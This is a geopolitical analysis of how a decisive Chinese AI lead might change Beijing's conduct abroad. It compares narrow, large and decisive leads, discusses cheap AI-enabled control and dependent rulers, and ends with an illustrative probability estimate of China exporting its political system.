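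Chinese developers could easily begin helping foreign rulers censor AI models on request. They have had to learn how to make a model avoid forbidden subjects while remaining useful, and a foreign ruler might pay them to do the same with a different list. These sales would resemble sales of facial recognition, where the buyer chooses whom to target.

The case for active promotion is much weaker. It would become stronger if Beijing extended its content rules to services that only foreigners use, or offered WAICO members cheap computing power in return for adopting those rules. It would also become stronger if Chinese models started refusing to help organise petitions in Atlanta as often as they refuse to help with petitions in Beijing. Researchers could check for that by repeating Liu and colleagues' experiment after every major release.

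## Working out what a decisive AI lead would change

Nearly all the evidence about China's conduct abroad comes from years when the United States was stronger. A China with a decisive AI lead would face no stronger rival, so it would lose some of its reasons for restraint, and it might also lose some of its reasons for interfering in other countries. How much would change depends first on how far ahead China was.

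### Narrow, large and decisive leads

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese data centres serve much of the developing world. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese developers and wants Washington to tighten chip controls and stop those developers from training on American models' outputs. Even the paper's bad scenario leaves China slightly behind, so it doesn't describe a dominant China.

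Anthropic suggests what a country might gain from a short AI lead. If a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had first use of a system that finds and combines software flaws on its own. Beijing might have spent the months of its lead breaking into the computer networks of foreign power grids and ministries, and kept some of that access after other countries caught up.

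Others expect much more from a lead. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that whoever leads on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will have a decisive military advantage. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, similar ideas became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT's release.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, wouldn't make it safe to invade a country with nuclear weapons. The defender could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, choose its plans by tossing a coin, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. An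 attacker trying to destroy the defender's weapons first would need many things to go right, with no chance to rehearse.

Fearon's argument applies to fewer countries than it seems to. Only nine of the 193 members of the United Nations have nuclear weapons, so a Chinese lead could be decisive against Mongolia without being decisive against North Korea. Some countries without them, such as Norway and Japan, rely on an American promise to defend them, which might look doubtful if keeping it meant fighting an AI hegemon. Nuclear weapons also deter only some kinds of pressure. India could credibly threaten to use them against an invading army, but not in response to a Chinese demand that its newspapers stop writing about Tibet.

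Even a monopoly on a powerful weapon doesn't guarantee that other countries will obey. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet in those years communists took over Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs and little wish to use them.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, says that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might sometimes be unable to. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring real military advantages but thinks they are easy to overstate. China might turn AGI into power faster than the United States because it already makes so much of the world's hardware. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* sees China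 as well placed to become the default supplier of AI infrastructure for factories and machines, especially in developing countries that want to industrialise.

The table gives a rough judgement of what each size of lead would change.

| China's lead | What it might look like | What would still restrain Beijing | Likely change abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A few months, like the American lead today | Sanctions, American forces and the knowledge that rivals will soon catch up | More hacking and bolder moves in East Asia, but little change elsewhere |
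| Large | One to two years, with better weapons and products to show for it | Nuclear weapons, and the fear that bullying would unite other countries | Harsher treatment of critics, and more rulers who rely on Chinese systems |
| Decisive | Other states cannot successfully resist, except perhaps those with nuclear weapons | For most countries, only Beijing's own aims | Depends mainly on what Beijing wants |

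### Controlling foreign populations with few people

Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. People can refuse orders or change sides, as Romania's army did during the revolution of 1989, but an AI system that identified protesters and directed drones at them might not.

Anthropic mainly discusses domestic repression, but the shortage of enforcers is worse abroad. In 2007 the United States had about 170,000 troops in Iraq, a country of nearly 30 million people, but struggled to control it. Few of the soldiers spoke Arabic. If AI could follow every phone call in the local language and identify the organisers of a revolt, a few thousand people might be able to do the work of those troops.

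Cheaper control matters only where Beijing has something to gain. Suppose that controlling Uruguay's politics would be worth $100 million a year to Beijing but would cost $5 billion a year (both figures are invented). If AI cut the cost to $50 million, Beijing would have a reason to do it, but if control were worth nothing, Beijing would have no reason to do it at any cost. Weiss disagrees with Beckley and Brands about how much Beijing would gain, and that disagreement would therefore matter much more than it does now.

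If AI made enforcement easy, Beijing might also not need to change a country's political system. It could silence its critics in Norway one by one, for example, without interfering with the parliament.

Watching people is also only one part of governing them. Fearon points out that even brilliant ideas from AGI would have to pass through organisations whose members want different things. If Beijing abolished Uruguay's elections, someone would still have to settle arguments about pensions and schools.

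Easier control therefore raises the chance of imposition most near China's borders, where Beijing already cares a good deal about who governs. A hostile government in Myanmar, for example, would be at greater risk than a friendly one in Uruguay.

### If the Party had less to fear

If the Party interferes abroad because it feels threatened, as the defensive view of China holds, it should interfere less once nobody can threaten it. A decisive lead would remove most of the danger from American sanctions and armed force. AI could also make an uprising at home so unlikely to succeed that the Party could safely ignore some criticism. An exile's speech in Toronto would then be an irritation at most, and Beijing might stop bothering her relatives.

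The United States became less willing to support some dictators after the Soviet Union collapsed. For decades it had supported Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire, as an ally against communism. When the Cold War ended, it no longer needed him and withdrew its support.

China's recent record is less encouraging. As the Party grew stronger, it seems to have become less willing to tolerate threats it once put up with. It began to dismantle Hong Kong's opposition in 2020, when China was far stronger than at the 1997 handover. The mass detention of Uyghurs and the bounties on Hong Kong exiles also date from the past decade.

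A decisive lead also wouldn't remove every threat. Party leaders can fear their own colleagues, as Mao did when he launched the Cultural Revolution. AI might also create new enemies. Fearon expects the main security dangers of AGI to come from individuals and small groups, who could use it to make biological weapons or run campaigns that destroy public trust. If he is right, dissidents with powerful models could worry Beijing more than dissidents do today.

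Beijing might feel least safe just before its lead became decisive, when rivals could see it coming and still had time to act. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. To get through this period, Beijing would probably expand its spying and its pressure on foreign governments. The organisations it built to do this might keep operating after the danger had passed.

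The hopeful argument is therefore weak for efforts to protect the regime abroad, because Beijing could keep pursuing exiles out of habit. It is stronger for efforts to actively promote or impose China's political system. China isn't trying to remake countries such as Uruguay now, and a Party that felt safer would have one less reason to start.

### Stopping other countries from catching up

A dominant power that wanted only security would still worry about losing its lead. American analysts already worry about losing theirs to China. CNAS advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Chinese officials can read this advice, and if China were ahead, they would expect its rivals to act on it.

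Situational Awareness also argues that only American leadership offers a realistic way to stop the spread of superintelligence and prevent humanity from destroying itself. A Chinese strategist could make the same case for Chinese leadership.

A leading power can control a technology abroad without changing other countries' political systems. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes how American export controls restrict China's computing power while domestic policies widen the gap. Washington persuaded the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China without changing the Dutch political system. In the 1970s and 1980s it also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up work towards nuclear weapons. Both were dictatorships for most of that time, and Washington didn't require free elections as part of the deal.

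AI would probably be harder to police. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues' volume that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets.

Suppose Beijing ordered Japan to close a promising AI laboratory. The Japanese government might comply, but newspapers would report the order, engineers would take their knowledge elsewhere, and a party that promised to reopen the laboratory could win the next election. To make the ban last, Beijing would want the police to watch the engineers, the press to avoid the subject, and no party to campaign on it. Those measures would impose much of the Chinese political system on Japan, even if Beijing didn't care about ideology.

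Whether the policing went that far would depend largely on how much hardware dangerous AI needed. CSIS cites estimates that a single leading model could need millions of chips by 2030, up from about 25,000 for GPT-4. Data centres of that size are hard to hide. Only a few factories make the best chips, so a hegemon that controlled those factories could restrict the supply and leave other countries' politics alone. It might also be able to switch chips off remotely. Miles Brundage, in the same volume as Vaynman and Volpe, suggests this as a possible penalty for breaking agreed safety rules. But if better methods let a university build dangerous AI with a few hundred chips, Beijing would have to monitor people as well as data centres.

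If Beijing ordered another country to close one laboratory, that would count as protecting the regime abroad. It would become imposition if Beijing forced the country to adopt political controls to make the closure last. Of the changes a decisive lead could bring, the need to defend it seems the most likely to push a China with limited aims towards imposition. Unusually, the countries most at risk would be rich democracies with good engineers, such as Japan and Britain, rather than poor countries that depend on Chinese loans.

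### Rulers with nowhere else to go

A decisive lead would also bring Beijing many more requests for help. Hudson Institute's *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia* (2026) argues that warnings about getting trapped in a Chinese AI ecosystem won't be enough to deter governments there from joining it, even if American technology is more advanced. If Chinese technology were the best as well as the cheapest, few governments would refuse it.

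A country could come to depend on Chinese AI in small steps. A president who faces riots might ask Beijing for a system that predicts protests. If it worked, he might let Chinese AI run the tax office and then the electricity grid. After ten years, his officials might no longer know how to manage either without it. With Beijing also controlling the updates, he would find it hard to refuse if it asked him to close a newspaper.

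Some countries have escaped this kind of dependence by changing suppliers. Egypt relied on Soviet weapons when President Anwar Sadat expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers in 1972, and it later turned to the United States. A country that depended on an AI hegemon would have no equally good supplier to turn to.

A dependent ruler can still have some leverage, because his patron may fear what would replace him. North Korea does nearly all its trade with China but built nuclear weapons against Beijing's wishes. China could have cut off its food and fuel, but it didn't want the state to collapse on its border. AI might weaken this protection by letting Beijing punish more precisely, for example by disabling the ruler's security service while leaving the hospitals running.

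Beijing would also have to decide who got its best AI. It has reportedly already considered limiting foreign access, although leaders of Chinese laboratories said the government hadn't pressed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Supplying friendly dictators first could make them much harder to overthrow, even if Beijing never asked anyone to copy its institutions.

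All this makes support on request very likely. It does less to make active promotion likely, because a hegemon with more requests than it can handle has little need to seek out other governments to support. The main danger is that a ruler will ask for support that his successors cannot end. An opposition party could win an election, find that Beijing controlled the tax system and the police databases, and have to govern on Beijing's terms.

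### Whether China's aims would expand

The United States' record up to 1895 was a very poor guide to what it would do next. That year it had the world's largest economy, a small army and little interest in governing people overseas. By the end of 1898 it had annexed Hawaii and taken the Philippines, Guam and Puerto Rico from Spain, and it occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934.

American aims grew again after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States sent troops to restore Haiti's elected president in 1994 and tried to build a democracy in Iraq after invading in 2003. If Doshi's theory that Beijing becomes more ambitious when America looks weaker is right, China's aims would grow in a similar way.

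China's restraint in recent decades is only weak evidence against such a change, because a government that planned to dominate other countries later would also have had reason to avoid wars and get rich through trade.

But the comparison with America is flawed, because many Americans already believed their political values were right for everyone, while the Party says other countries should choose their own systems. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one American commenter contrasted American arguments over "America First" with conversations in China, where people were usually confused about what other policy a country would have. A few conversations are weak evidence, but they fit Rolland's finding that the Party has no creed to spread.

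A decisive lead in AI could give the Chinese Communist Party a motive to export its political system. If it beat the United States to such a powerful technology, the Party would find it easy to believe that its system was superior, and many foreigners might agree. It could then start to promote that system out of pride. The system might also spread without Beijing promoting it, if other governments chose to copy it.

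Much would also depend on who succeeded Xi, now 73. A leader who wanted to remake the world today would need millions of officials and soldiers, and some would stall. If AI did their work, one person's convictions could matter even more than Mao's did. That would make both extremes more likely, since a leader who cared only about China could also ignore officials who wanted a bigger role abroad.

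### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one

People who discuss a Chinese AI lead often combine a forecast of how China would behave with a judgement about whether America would behave better. Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, started the LessWrong discussion by asking why so many people assume Chinese AGI would be worse. Some commenters pointed to America's courts, elections and free press, which might restrain a government with AGI, and to the Party's secrecy, which could hide accidents and reckless decisions. Another thought American calls for an AI "Manhattan Project" sounded like a call for global domination.

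The answer to Tomás B.'s question doesn't settle how China would behave abroad. The United States has tried to change the governments of a greater number of distant countries than China has, so an American hegemon might interfere more often in countries such as Peru. A Chinese hegemon might leave Peru's elections alone and still be worse for its critics everywhere, because no Chinese court or election could stop it from pursuing them. Someone could therefore prefer an American lead while expecting China to leave most political systems as they are.

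Another reply to Tomás B. argued that people rarely face a choice between American and Chinese AGI, and that a more realistic choice is whether China reaches AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States or 3 to 6 months after. China wouldn't be an AI hegemon in either case. Nor would it be one in either of Anthropic's scenarios, so an argument for slowing China down doesn't have to assume that China would dominate the world if it succeeded.

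### Whether Beijing wants such a lead

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that Beijing is seriously pursuing AGI. He traces the goal to a 2017 government plan that listed general AI among its research subjects. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, to seize the advantage in AI. That August, the government's "AI+" plan set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson believes Beijing treats advanced research and the spread of AI through the economy as two parts of one strategy. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* also describes projects in that city as steps towards general AI.

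Much of Johnson's evidence is ambiguous, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a model that factories and hospitals adapt to their own needs. The competitions he cites in Inner Mongolia and Anhui were about applying AI, which fits that broader meaning better. A more convincing example is an institute in Beijing, founded in 2020 with government support, that aims to build AI agents with core human mental abilities.

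Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China isn't racing towards AGI. They say its leaders haven't made AGI a national target and mainly want companies to adopt AI so that the economy relies less on cheap exports. They add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that American AI companies use the idea of a race to argue against regulation.

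Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, on building an AI that acts in the physical world and learns from the results. But Chinese companies have less money for such projects than their American rivals. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

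CNAS calls China's approach a messy, still-developing mix. It says AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley. This view seems more persuasive than either of the stronger claims because it allows for both the companies' ambitions and the government's emphasis on adoption.

Even if it were proven that Beijing wanted AGI, that would be little evidence of how it would treat other countries, because a government could want AGI either because it feared an American one or because it hoped to dominate the world. Johnson expects the Party to influence how Chinese AI systems are "exported", but selling AI abroad is different from exporting one-party rule.

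If Beijing mostly cares about adoption, it probably hasn't planned for a decisive lead. A Chinese company might then surprise the government with a breakthrough, and leaders would have to decide quickly what to do with it.

### An illustrative estimate

A forecast depends heavily on why China has been restrained so far. The figures below are illustrative. "Export" means actively promoting or imposing China's political system outside the territory China claims.

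If China has been restrained mostly because its aims are limited, the chance that it would export its political system after gaining a decisive AI lead might be 10 per cent. Its aims could still grow, or it could impose political controls to protect its lead. If it has been restrained mostly because its means are limited, the chance might be 60 per cent. The chance isn't higher because Beijing could often get other countries to obey without changing their political systems.

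Someone who puts 60 per cent on limited aims and 40 per cent on limited means would get:

(0.60 × 0.10) + (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30

| Credence in limited aims | Credence in limited means | Chance of export |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |

Each change of 10 percentage points in the credence moves the forecast by 5 points, so a single piece of evidence tends to make little difference. In the earlier illustration about Mongolia, an undecided reader went from 50 per cent for limited aims to either 61 or 53 per cent, which would lower the forecast from 35 per cent to 29.5 or 33.5 per cent.

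The forecast depends more on the assumption that a China with limited aims would have only a 10 per cent chance of exporting its system. Someone who gives weight to America's expansion after 1895 might raise that figure to 30 per cent, which would raise the forecast from 30 to 42 per cent if their credence in limited aims stayed at 60 per cent. More evidence of China's past restraint would do little to change this person's mind, because they already accept that China's aims have been limited and expect power to change those aims.

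If the lead were large but not decisive, other countries could still retaliate, so both of the original chances should fall. If they fell to 5 per cent under limited aims and 25 per cent under limited means, the person who is 60 per cent confident in limited aims would forecast a 13 per cent chance.

All these forecasts are for export to at least one country. The chance for any particular country must be lower, unless it is the only plausible target. The chance for Peru should therefore be far below 30 per cent. It should be closer to that figure for Mongolia, which borders China, and for Japan, which could build a rival AI.
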